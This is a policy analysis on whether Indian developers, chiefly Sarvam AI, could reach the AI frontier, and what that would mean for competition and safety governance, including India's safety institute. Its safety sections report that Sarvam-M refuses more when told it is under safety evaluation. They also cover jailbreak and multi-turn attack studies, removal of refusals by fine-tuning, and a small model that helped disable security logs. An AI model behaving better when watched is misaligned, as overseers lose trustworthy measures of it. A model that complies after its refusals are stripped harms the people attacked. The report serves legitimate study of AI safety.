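# Whether Indian frontier models would change global AI competition and safety governance

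## The question, and how far Indian developers are from the frontier

Several companies and research groups in India train large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) from scratch, but none has yet made one comparable to the best American and Chinese models. The Institute of South Asian Studies (2026), a research institute in Singapore, treats the most capable models as strategic assets that affect a state's capacity, economy and leverage abroad, and names the United States and China as the leaders in building them. The question is what would follow for competition and safety rules if an Indian developer caught up.

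There are three possible answers. India might join the AI race, a competition in which each developer or state fears losing if it is later than a rival, and the leaders might then hurry more because they had another competitor to watch. India might gain influence in international negotiations on AI safety, because other governments would need the consent of a state whose companies build the systems under discussion. Or little might change, with the leaders continuing at the pace they set for each other and India's influence depending on the same things it does now. More than one answer could be partly true, since an Indian model could leave the race unchanged and still give India more influence in negotiations.

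### Terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence at the time. A *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains such models itself, rather than only building products on someone else's. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), not operations per second.

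Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, then run and modify the model. A *safety institute* is a state-backed body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and develops ways of measuring them. A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them.

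### Two tests of "frontier"

The definition of a frontier model above is relative, so applying it requires a common measure. The most convenient is the Intelligence Index, a single score that combines a set of tests Artificial Analysis runs on models from different developers. The company's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that six laboratories had a model above 50 on the index by mid-July 2026, up from two in early June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 57.

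Legislators have preferred fixed compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on its provider. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

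Each test has weaknesses. For the relative test, nobody has agreed how many points behind the leader still counts as "about as capable", and a model that passes in July can fail in December without having changed. The legal thresholds measure the compute used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what it can do. GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. That puts it over the European threshold, even though it was far behind the frontier by late 2026. The EU Act uses compute as a proxy for capability that matches or exceeds that of the most advanced models, so it ultimately depends on the relative test too. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model has such capability.

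Both tests matter for India because rival laboratories react to what a model can do, while regulators in Brussels and Sacramento look first at how much compute went into training it.

Sarvam AI, the Bengaluru start-up whose models are the main evidence below, uses "frontier" more loosely. It says its largest model matches "most open and closed-source frontier models of its class", where "class" means size. In the relative sense, a frontier model has to be near the best models of any size.

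### The Indian programme

Much of the Indian work runs through the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme run by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with about ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million) over five years. By August 2026 the government had picked 20 proposals for foundation models, which are general models that others can build on. According to a minister's statement to parliament, reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), twelve were for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight were for small language models. The applicants keep the intellectual property.

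The minister also gave a figure for subsidised computing: 237 approved projects with about 9.3 million hours of GPU time between them, a GPU being the type of chip on which developers train models. A rough conversion helps to place that number. If every hour ran on an Nvidia H100 chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is a fair rate for a well-run training job, the total would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is enough for one model slightly over the European line, and the projects number 237. (Whether the figure includes the chips that went to the 20 model builders is unclear.)

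Besides Sarvam, three developers are often mentioned. BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, makes multilingual models for Indian languages. Soket AI, a start-up, won the Mission's support in 2025 to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters. Gnani.ai works on voice and has launched a speech-to-speech model. BharatGen and Gnani.ai showed their work next to Sarvam's at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to ICAI's *India's Sovereign AI Surge*. The paper praises the models more for fluency in many languages and efficient operation than for raw ability. That fits the government's emphasis on applications. Press Information Bureau's *Building Homegrown AI for a Digital India* (2026), an official paper from the week of the summit, calls for models grounded in Indian languages, local data and real-world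 contexts.

In the same reply to parliament, the government cited India's third place in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy ranking of November 2025. That placing can mislead because the ranking rates a country's AI activity as a whole, and a country can rank third without having any model near the frontier.

### Sarvam-105B

Sarvam-105B, the largest model Sarvam AI has released, is the best evidence of how far Indian developers have come. Its predecessor, Sarvam-M, was adapted from a model by the French company Mistral. Sarvam built the 105B model, announced at the February summit, entirely by itself, from model design and data preparation to the last stage of training. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes three stages of training. The first was pre-training on 12 trillion tokens (word fragments) of code, web pages, mathematics, specialist texts and material in the ten most-spoken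 Indian languages, some of it synthetic. The second was supervised fine-tuning on selected prompts and answers, including safety examples. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks in mathematics, coding and web search, and training strengthened whatever scored well. All of this took place in India, on computing power that the IndiaAI Mission subsidised.

The model is a "mixture of experts". Most of its 105 billion parameters are in 128 blocks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them to process each token. *Sarvam 105b*, a page from Vultr, a cloud company that hosts the model, lists eight chosen experts plus one that always runs, for about 10.3 billion active parameters per token. The model therefore takes less compute to run than one of the same size that uses all its parameters for every token. It also takes less compute to train, which matters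 for the calculation below.

Sarvam chose three open-weight models of similar size for comparison, all from the second half of 2025: GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI and Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba.

| Test | Sarvam-105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.6 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
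| AIME 25 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| Beyond AIME (harder mathematics) | 69.1 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programming problems) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| Tau2 (multi-step tasks with tools) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |
| Arena Hard v2 (open-ended requests) | 71.0 | 68.1 | 88.5 | 68.2 |

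On this evidence, Sarvam-105B is comparable to the models Sarvam AI chose to measure it against. It leads on some benchmarks and trails by a point or two on others. Its clear weakness is software engineering. It keeps up on self-contained programming puzzles, but it trails GLM-4.5-Air by more than twelve points on SWE-bench Verified, where the model has to find and fix a fault in an existing body of code. In Sarvam AI's second comparison, with larger models of an earlier generation, it comes last of five on the same test, scoring 45.0 against 48.9 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.1 for OpenAI's o4-mini. The company acknowledges the limits of these comparisons and notes that the newest models elsewhere come from much larger clusters and budgets.

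In Indian languages, Sarvam claims a lead over every model it tested. It wrote 110 prompts in English, had them translated into 22 Indian languages in both native and Latin script, and used another model to judge pairs of answers. Sarvam-105B won 90% of the comparisons on average. The judge was Google's Gemini 3, and the reference answers for checking correctness came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so even in Indian languages Sarvam relied on American frontier models to evaluate its own. A lead in Odia or Santali may be very valuable to Indian users, but it does not make Sarvam-105B a frontier general-purpose model.

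Sarvam-105B did less well in outside testing. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), published in April, reports a score of 18 for the larger model on the Intelligence Index, compared with 23 for GLM-4.5-Air and 33 for GPT-OSS-120B, two of the three models Sarvam had picked as peers. On a hard test of coding and command-line work, Sarvam-105B solved 1.5% of the tasks, while GLM-4.5-Air solved 20.5%. It also tended to answer factual questions it should have declined, and got many wrong. Its best results were on agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools. It scored 25 on these, compared with 21 for GLM-4.5-Air. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference from Sarvam's own table. Every model scores near the top on several of the tests in that table, and the index includes more of the kind of work on which Sarvam-105B is weak.

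A score of 18 is far below the frontier of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 at its release in June 2026, apparently on the same version of the index. Even if the versions differed, such revisions seem to shift scores by only a few points, far less than this gap. LLM Stats, a site that collects published results, shows a similar pattern. Its *GPT-5.2 vs Sarvam-105B* (2026) has GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, ahead on all six tests for which both have a score. Its *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B vs Sarvam-105B* (2026) has Alibaba's open-weight Chinese model ahead on all nine, so the gap is not only between open and closed models or between India and America.

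### The November 2026 update

On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released new weights for the model as Sarvam-105B-1711. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026) reports that, in Sarvam's own testing, the average score across eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 for the February version to 73.9, and the score on the company's measure of Indian-language ability rose from 30.1 to 79.1. A compressed version runs on a single workstation graphics card.

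Sarvam places the model in the "Flash-Lite" class, named after Google's lightest models. Kanchwala, in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, cites a comparison that a user posted on X, in which Sarvam's model scores 73.9, a tenth of a point behind Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, at 66.3. Those two are the economy models of their families. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* presents that model as the fastest and most cost-effective of its generation, for high-volume, time-sensitive jobs. In the GPT-5.6 family, Luna was the name of the lowest-scoring of three versions. Sarvam's selling point is price, which Faisal (2026), in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model*, gives as about $0.15 per million tokens. By Sarvam's reckoning, that is less than a fifth of what Google charges. So by late 2026 an Indian company could match the leading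 laboratories' cheapest current models on everyday agent work, which it could not do nine months earlier.

The distance to their best models is harder to put in one number because Artificial Analysis has since made its index more difficult, and Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* shows no score for the company's model on the new version. On an intermediate version of the index in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 53, while the third-best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 Flash, had 42. The leading developers have also moved on to longer tasks, which eight conversational-agent tests don't cover. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer in which each task takes about 40 minutes.

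### How much compute

Training compute can be estimated from two published numbers. For each token in the training data, the model's forward pass costs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more. That gives the usual rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For Sarvam-105B, training compute comes to 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion, or about 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The European threshold is about 13 times this figure, and the Californian threshold is about 135 times.

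The estimate is rough, but no plausible correction would put the model above either threshold. It covers only pre-training, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would have to use more than twelve times as much compute as pre-training to bring the total to 10²⁵. Even wrongly counting all 105 billion parameters as active gives only 7.6 × 10²⁴. The November version probably changes the estimate little. Sarvam AI's developer page, *Sarvam-105B*, lists the same 12 trillion pre-training tokens with the new weights, which suggests that the improvement came from later stages of training that use less compute.

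Compute alone is a poor way to rank models from different years. By this calculation, Sarvam-105B used less than a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, yet it scores 90.6 on MMLU, where OpenAI reported 86.4 for GPT-4 in 2023. Developers now get more capability from each operation. An Indian model might therefore come close to the frontier with less compute than the leaders use, or cross the European compute threshold and still be well behind.

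### The trillion-parameter plan

Sarvam's bid for the frontier depends on a model it has not finished building. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar announced the model at the company's first developer conference, which IT之家's *印度人工智能企业 Sarvam AI 将开发 T 级模型* (2026) dates to 30 July 2026. He said Sarvam was building it in India, from scratch, with more than a trillion parameters, to compete in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research. Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reports that he expected it within six months, or by the end of January 2027. The target is ambitious if only because coding is the current model's weakest field.

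Whether the new model would cross a legal threshold depends on how many of its parameters are active per token and how many tokens it trains on. Sarvam has published neither number. If 5% of the model's trillion parameters were active, that would be 50 billion. This is close to the proportion in Alibaba's large models; Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 17 billion active out of 397 billion. If the proportion were about 10%, as in Sarvam-105B, about 100 billion would be active.

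| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ | 2% |
| Sarvam-105B | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ | 7% |
| Trillion-parameter model, same data as Sarvam-105B | 50 billion (assumed) | 12 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 36% |
| The same, at the EU line | 50 billion (assumed) | 33 trillion | 10²⁵ | 100% |
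| More active parameters, at the EU line | 100 billion (assumed) | 17 trillion | 10²⁵ | 100% |
| At California's line | 50 billion (assumed) | 333 trillion | 10²⁶ | 1,000% |

Sarvam could therefore reach the European compute threshold. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need hardly more training data than the company used for its small model, Sarvam-30B, and one with 50 billion would need nearly three times what it used for Sarvam-105B. If Sarvam then offered the model in the EU, it would come under the AI Act's systemic-risk duties. A six-month project will not reach California's compute threshold, which would take 167 trillion tokens with 100 billion active parameters or 333 trillion with 50 billion. Even if it did, Sarvam's revenue would be too low for the heavier Californian duties to apply for some time. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*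 (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that the company took in ₹45.1 crore in the financial year 2026, which is about $5 million, or a hundredth of California's revenue threshold.

The relative test is likely to be the harder one. A trillion parameters no longer sets a model apart. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion, with 95 billion active, and in September it scored 40 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, when the leading models scored 53. If Sarvam matched that score with a model less than half the size, it would have a good open-weight model but not a frontier one. To reach the frontier in early 2027, it would also have to match models newer than September's.

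There has been little news of progress. According to Dhruvaraj, Sarvam was still building the model in late August. Faisal reports that in November Kumar announced further releases over the following two weeks, but these were for vision, speech and small devices. Critics were asking at the time why a company that had won public support to build an Indian model had just opened a service hosting mostly Chinese ones. Kumar replied that the service did not conflict with training Sarvam's own models. Sarvam's developer page still lists the 105-billion-parameter model as its most capable, and about two months remain on the schedule Kumar gave in July.

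## What Indian developers do about safety

Sarvam wants its trillion-parameter model to work on cybersecurity and scientific research, two fields in which a capable model could also help an attacker. So it matters what the company does about safety before the model exists. Developers use "safety" to mean several activities, three of which are worth distinguishing.

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a phishing message. Before release, the developer can also test the model for dangerous abilities, including helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and escaping the control of the people running it. Testers usually work around the refusals to find out what the model can do, not only what it will agree to do, because a determined user would work around them too. A developer can also commit in advance to acting on the test results,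 normally by publishing a safety framework.

Doing one of these does not replace the others. A model that refuses every harmful request in a test may still have harmful abilities that a user could bring out by removing the refusals. A company may test thoroughly, find something alarming and release the model anyway, because it never decided what would be too dangerous to release.

### How Sarvam trains its models to refuse

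Sarvam AI did its safety training during supervised fine-tuning. It began with a "unified taxonomy" of risks, which covers both standard harms and ones specific to India. It also wrote an internal specification of how its models should behave, inspired by the "constitutions" that frontier developers have published. The training data has to cover situations involving the risks in the taxonomy, and the specification defines a good answer in each. Because the specification is internal, nobody outside the company can check the models against it.

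Sarvam then used automated red-teaming to find prompts that its ordinary safety data would miss. In this technique, software, often another language model, generates many adversarial prompts, and the developer keeps the ones that draw out harmful answers. Sarvam paired these prompts with safe answers that followed its policy and trained the models on the pairs.

This approach is standard and reasonable, but it does not guarantee safe behaviour. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that a small Tamil model's fine-tuning data included 47 examples of refusing a request to switch off the security logs on an office laptop in order to take files. An intermediate version of the model answered that request anyway, and so did the released version, which agreed and then listed Windows menu steps that do not exist. The paper concludes that safety examples in the training data "are not evidence of safe behaviour".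 Sarvam's models are far larger and its safety data is probably much better, but the same caution applies to any developer that describes its training without publishing tests of the outcome.

The reinforcement learning that followed fine-tuning may also have weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests. It rewarded correct answers, working code, following instructions and writing well, but Sarvam lists no reward for refusing a harmful request. Sarvam also left out KL regularisation, a common penalty that keeps a model close to the version that entered the stage. Sarvam says the penalty conflicts with maximising the reward, and many other developers omit it too. But the penalty would also have helped preserve the refusals, which researchers have known since 2023 can be weakened by further training on harmless material. Running the same harmful prompts before and after reinforcement learning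 would show whether this happened to Sarvam-105B, but the benchmarks Sarvam published with the model include no such comparison.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

None of Sarvam's published benchmarks measures how much the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or whether it would deceive the people overseeing it. The programming scores are only indirect evidence of how much it could help with a cyberattack.

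Sarvam AI mentions no safety tests on its developer page for the new weights in its November update. The one known limitation it lists is that the model's reasoning can use up the tokens a developer has allowed for the answer. Sarvam may have run tests that it has not published. In its technical account and developer page, the company describes how it trains refusals but includes no test for dangerous abilities and no rule for acting on the results of one.

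An older model's published evaluations are similar. NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m*, an information page for the model Sarvam adapted from Mistral's in 2025, lists many evaluations, covering school and competition mathematics, common sense, general knowledge and Indian languages. The closest to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which uses 817 questions to check whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The page also has a results table for 21 European languages that doesn't include Sarvam-M, so the page was probably not prepared with much care.

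### What outside researchers found

Outside tests have focused on refusals. The most informative is a study from the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Pilani. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) compared Sarvam-M with three foreign open-weight models on 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests, each given in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. A short note before each request also varied. The plain version said only that the model was a helpful assistant, while the most explicit added that this was a formal safety evaluation and that a red team was scoring the answers. Another language model, which was not told the model, language or note behind each answer, then classified the 47,880 answers as refusals or compliance.

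The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused. The figures for Indian languages are simple averages over the five.

| Model | English, plain note | Indian languages, plain note | Indian languages, told of a safety test | Gap between best and worst of the six languages, plain note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 82.4 | 79.1 | 90.3 | 5.5 points |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 71.9 | 83.1 | 92.5 | 21.1 points |
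| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 80.9 | 68.4 | 88.4 | 17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 75.9 | 69.4 | 86.5 | 19.1 points |

Sarvam-M was the most consistent of the four models across languages. It refused at roughly the same rate in every language tested, while Alibaba's models refused far less often in Tamil or Kannada than in English. That is an achievement for a company whose purpose is to serve Indian languages. Sarvam probably deserves the credit, because NVIDIA lists the base version of Mistral's model as Sarvam-M's starting point, and base models normally have no refusal training.

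Sarvam-M's refusal rate is less impressive, since it helped with about one in five harmful requests even without attempts to trick it. It also refused more often when told that it was being tested for safety, by about 11 percentage points in the Indian languages. A note that the conversation was being logged to improve the product made no significant difference, but a note that a safety team would review the logs raised its refusals. A tester who makes the purpose obvious will therefore get a better result than ordinary users do. Part of the rise was general caution, since the model also refused more harmless requests, up from 4.8% to 9.1%.

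The true refusal rates may be somewhat lower than the table suggests. Garg and colleagues took the harmful prompts from IndicAlign, a public collection of fine-tuning data for Indian languages. Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar helped create it, so some of the prompts may have been in Sarvam-M's training data. A native speaker who reviewed a sample of the Telugu labels disagreed with about a fifth of them. In every disagreement, the judging model had labeled the response a refusal and the reviewer considered it compliant.

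The Indian government has tested Sarvam-M as well. MeitY's *Inspect India Evals* (2026) is a set of six tests built on Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Safety Institute. One test uses direct harmful requests in several languages. Another spreads an attack over three turns of conversation, starting with a fictional or official-sounding pretext and escalating. A third concerns public digital services such as Aadhaar, the biometric identity system, and UPI, the payments network. In this test, a model should explain how to enrol but refuse to help forge a document, so it can fail by refusing too much or too little.

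Sarvam-M refused all five direct requests and four of the five conversational attacks, and it handled all five questions on public services correctly. The ministry ran this pilot with only five items per test and asks readers to treat the results as indicative. They are compatible with the less favourable result from Pilani, because a model that refuses 79% of harmful requests would still refuse five out of five about 31% of the time. All five models in the pilot refused every direct request, so that test did not distinguish between them. The ministry recommends at least 50 items per test, which would give more reliable numbers but would still measure only whether models refuse and how well they know India.

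*IndicJR*, a paper by two researchers at Oracle (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), reports a much worse figure for Sarvam. Sarvam 1 Base, an early and very small model, failed to refuse 96% of prompts that carried an attack, compared with 51% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is weak evidence about the safety of Sarvam's models. The tasks inside the prompts were harmless ones drawn from Wikipedia, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the model went along with the manipulative text around the task. Fewer than a fifth of the Sarvam model's answers were in the required format, and malformed answers counted as abstentions, so the 96% seems to cover only the correctly formatted ones. The model was also a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant or to refuse requests.

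All of these results are for older models, and Sarvam has since withdrawn Sarvam-M from its own service. Sarvam-105B has newer safety data and may well refuse more reliably, but none of the three studies tested whether it does. The studies also did not measure dangerous abilities in any model.

### What the developers have promised

Sarvam has made public promises about its conduct, though on other subjects. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India's IT minister announced voluntary pledges called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* lists Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket among the Indian participants, alongside global frontier developers.

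Under the first of two pledges, companies contribute anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Under the second, they work with governments and local organisations on datasets and tests for languages and cultures that existing benchmarks neglect. Participants remain free to choose tools and methods of evaluation.

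The second pledge could help with safety. The Pilani results show that a company that tested Alibaba's models only in English would overestimate how often they refuse in Tamil. But the pledge's stated aim is that AI should work well across languages, and a company could fully keep it by measuring translation and general knowledge. As Construction World describes them, neither pledge commits a developer to look for dangerous abilities, set a limit on acceptable risk or hold back a model that exceeds it. BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, too, have therefore made promises about usage data and languages that leave open whether and how they test for severe risks.

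The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed around the Seoul summit of May 2024, deal with those matters. Signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them, and to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework covering these promises by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The commitments were voluntary too, and several signatories missed the deadline. Still, outsiders can hold a company to a published framework. The New Delhi pledges include no comparable commitments, even though some of the world's leading developers took part in them.

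No Indian company was among the sixteen original signatories or the four that had joined by early 2025. India's distance from the frontier does not fully explain this, because the signatories included organisations that were not leaders, such as Naver of South Korea and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Naver and G42 later published safety frameworks, although neither had a model that rivalled the best.

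### Whether a developer this far behind needs a framework

There is a reasonable case that Sarvam doesn't yet need a safety framework. These frameworks mainly address catastrophic harms, where the risk from a new model depends on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. Anyone can download open-weight models that are stronger than Sarvam-105B was at its release, so an attacker would use those instead.

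This argument holds up well for the February model. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B, one of the stronger alternatives, in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for misuse in biology and cybersecurity and concluded that it still stayed below the company's own "High" threshold for dangerous ability. Sarvam-105B is less capable, so it very probably wouldn't reach that threshold after similar fine-tuning either. Tests for dangerous abilities also require specialists and money, and Sarvam's revenue was only about $5 million last year.

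The argument that attackers have better tools elsewhere is weaker for Indian languages, because in Sarvam's own comparison no other model it tested wrote them as well. Writing fake bank alerts in Odia takes fluency but hardly any scientific knowledge. The ministry's test set covers this kind of abuse, including requests for phishing messages that imitate UPI fraud warnings. Better refusals and monitoring for misuse, tested in the relevant languages, would help prevent such harms, while a framework written for biological weapons would do little about them.

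The argument would also no longer apply if Sarvam succeeds. Kumar's schedule has the trillion-parameter model due by the end of January 2027. One of its intended uses is cybersecurity, an area where frontier developers commonly set thresholds. Sarvam would need time to prepare tests, and a company that chooses its threshold after seeing the results will be tempted to put it just above them. Sarvam's agent scores jumped between February and November, which shows how fast the situation can change.

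Cost is a poor reason to delay a safety framework, because its commitments can be conditional. Sarvam could state now that it will test for cyber and biological abilities before releasing any model that outperforms the open-weight models other organisations have already tested. This would require almost no work on its present model, and everyone would know what to expect from the next one.

### If the weights were at the frontier

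Sarvam publishes the weights of its 105-billion-parameter model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute them. This is mostly a benefit when the model is weak. Indian companies can run the model on their own machines, and researchers can examine Sarvam's models without asking permission, as the Pilani group did with Sarvam-M.

Releasing the weights of a frontier model would carry more risk because the developer can't recall them. When a company serves a model only through its own systems, it can block an abusive customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. Sarvam withdrew Sarvam-M from its service, but copies that people have already downloaded still work.

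Whoever holds the weights can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers did this to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model in 2023 for less than $200. Doing the same to a trillion-parameter model would cost more, but still a tiny fraction of the cost of training one. The safety work that Sarvam has described, from the list of risks to the red-teaming, would then protect people from careless users and casual abusers but not from a competent attacker. The risk from such an attacker depends on whether the model has the dangerous ability in the first place.

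Testing would therefore have to come before release, and testers would have to examine a version with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS-120B. They would also need to leave a margin of safety for later gains in capability, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, for instance by connecting it to better tools. A developer that finds a problem a year later can do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

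The harm an Indian open-weight release could add depends on what other models people can download by then. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been trailing the best closed ones by some months. If that continued, an open Indian model at the frontier would make its abilities available to everyone some months earlier than otherwise. Defenders would lose that time, which they could have used to fix vulnerable software with the help of closed models. Sarvam could avoid most of this added harm by first offering the model through its own service, then publishing the weights once it had tested them and others had released something comparable.

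## The IndiaAI Safety Institute and India's rules for developers

If Sarvam were about to release its trillion-parameter model without testing it for dangerous abilities, the Indian government could in principle test the model itself or order Sarvam to test it. The first would require a competent safety institute, and the second would require a law. Officials disagree about whether India's safety institute exists yet, and in early December 2026 the country had no law on AI.

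### How the institute is meant to work

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. Researchers at Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, had been discussing the idea since the previous summer. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) examined whether India needed one, and *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) sketched what it might look like. According to the official announcement, *India Takes the Lead* (IndiaAI, 2025), the institute belongs to Safe and Trusted AI, one of the seven parts of the IndiaAI Mission, and has a "hub and spoke" structure, in which a central hub assigns projects to universities, companies and research bodies.

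In May 2025 IndiaAI, the government division that runs the Mission, invited partners to apply. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the hub would decide what each cell worked on. The institute's mandate covers research on Indian tools and benchmarks, guidelines suited to India, training, and preparation for "next-generation AI systems". Only the last might refer to frontier models, and IndiaAI did not elaborate.

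A network of universities costs less than a large new agency and suits some kinds of testing. A university in Chennai, for example, is well placed to test how models behave in Tamil. But a developer that hands over an unreleased frontier model wants strong security and few people with access. Testing such a model across many cells would make leaks more likely, so the hub would probably need its own team of testers.

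The government was slow to say whether the institute would have any power over developers. In December 2024 an opposition member of parliament, Derek O'Brien, asked whether it would be an adviser or a regulator, and how the government would choose its members. The junior minister's written reply, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), describes GPU tenders, fellowships and data labs in 27 towns, but answers neither question. A later official paper, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), gives the institute an advisory role that covers research, draft standards, testing methods and "technical guidance to regulators and industry".

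### The thirteen projects

The Mission has approved thirteen projects under Safe and Trusted AI. It had chosen eight by December 2024, before Vaishnaw announced the institute. It picked the other five from more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

| Kind | Projects |
|---|---|
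| Deepfake detection (3) | A detection and governance system (IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras); audio-visual deepfakes and forged signatures (IIT Mandi with a state forensic service); real-time detection of faked voices (IIT Kharagpur) |
| Bias and fairness (4) | Synthetic data to reduce bias in datasets (IIT Roorkee); bias in health care (NIT Raipur); tools for assessing fairness (IIIT Delhi with a government telecoms centre); gender bias in language models for farming (Digital Futures Lab, Karya) |
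| Privacy and unlearning (2) | Privacy-preserving machine learning (IIT Delhi and others); making generative models forget things they have learned (IIT Jodhpur) |
| Explainability (1) | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security uses (DIAT Pune, Mindgraph) |
| Auditing and testing (3) | ParakhAI, a toolkit for auditing algorithms with public participation (Civic Data Labs); Track-LLM, on transparency and risk assessment for language models (Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and others); Anvil, a penetration-testing tool for generative AI (Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad) |

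Judging by their published titles and themes, none of the thirteen projects tests a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities. The closest is Anvil, which involves penetration testing. In this kind of test, testers try to break into a system to find its weak points. With a language model, this usually means tricking it into revealing private data or ignoring its instructions. The results show how easily an attacker could misuse or subvert the model, but not whether the model is capable enough to help someone attack a power grid.

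The unlearning project might also become relevant. Researchers in the United States have used unlearning on open-weight models to remove knowledge useful for making biological weapons, although further training can often restore it. The Indian project's title does not indicate that it has the same aim.

Most of the projects make sense for the problems India has now. Criminals already use faked voices and forged videos to defraud people, and a biased model in a clinic or a farm advice service could harm many users. But if Sarvam's next model were much more capable than its current one, the finished projects would do little to help the government decide whether the model was safe to release.

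### Whether the institute exists

Officials have given conflicting accounts of the institute's status. IndiaAI wrote in January 2025 that the institute "will be set up", and in May that it "has been established". In July, Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* described what was apparently the same invitation to partners as a call "to set up" the institute. The February 2026 paper lists the institute among bodies the government should establish, but then recommends "adequate resources" for it as if it already existed. A month later, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it as already at work.

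On 7 October 2026, the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, told a telecoms conference in New Delhi that the thirteen projects were in place and that the Mission meant to add more after the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). In Indian official usage, constituting a body means creating it by a formal order, which usually names its members and functions. The headline of a Hindustan Times opinion piece from the week before, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), implies that India still lacks one.

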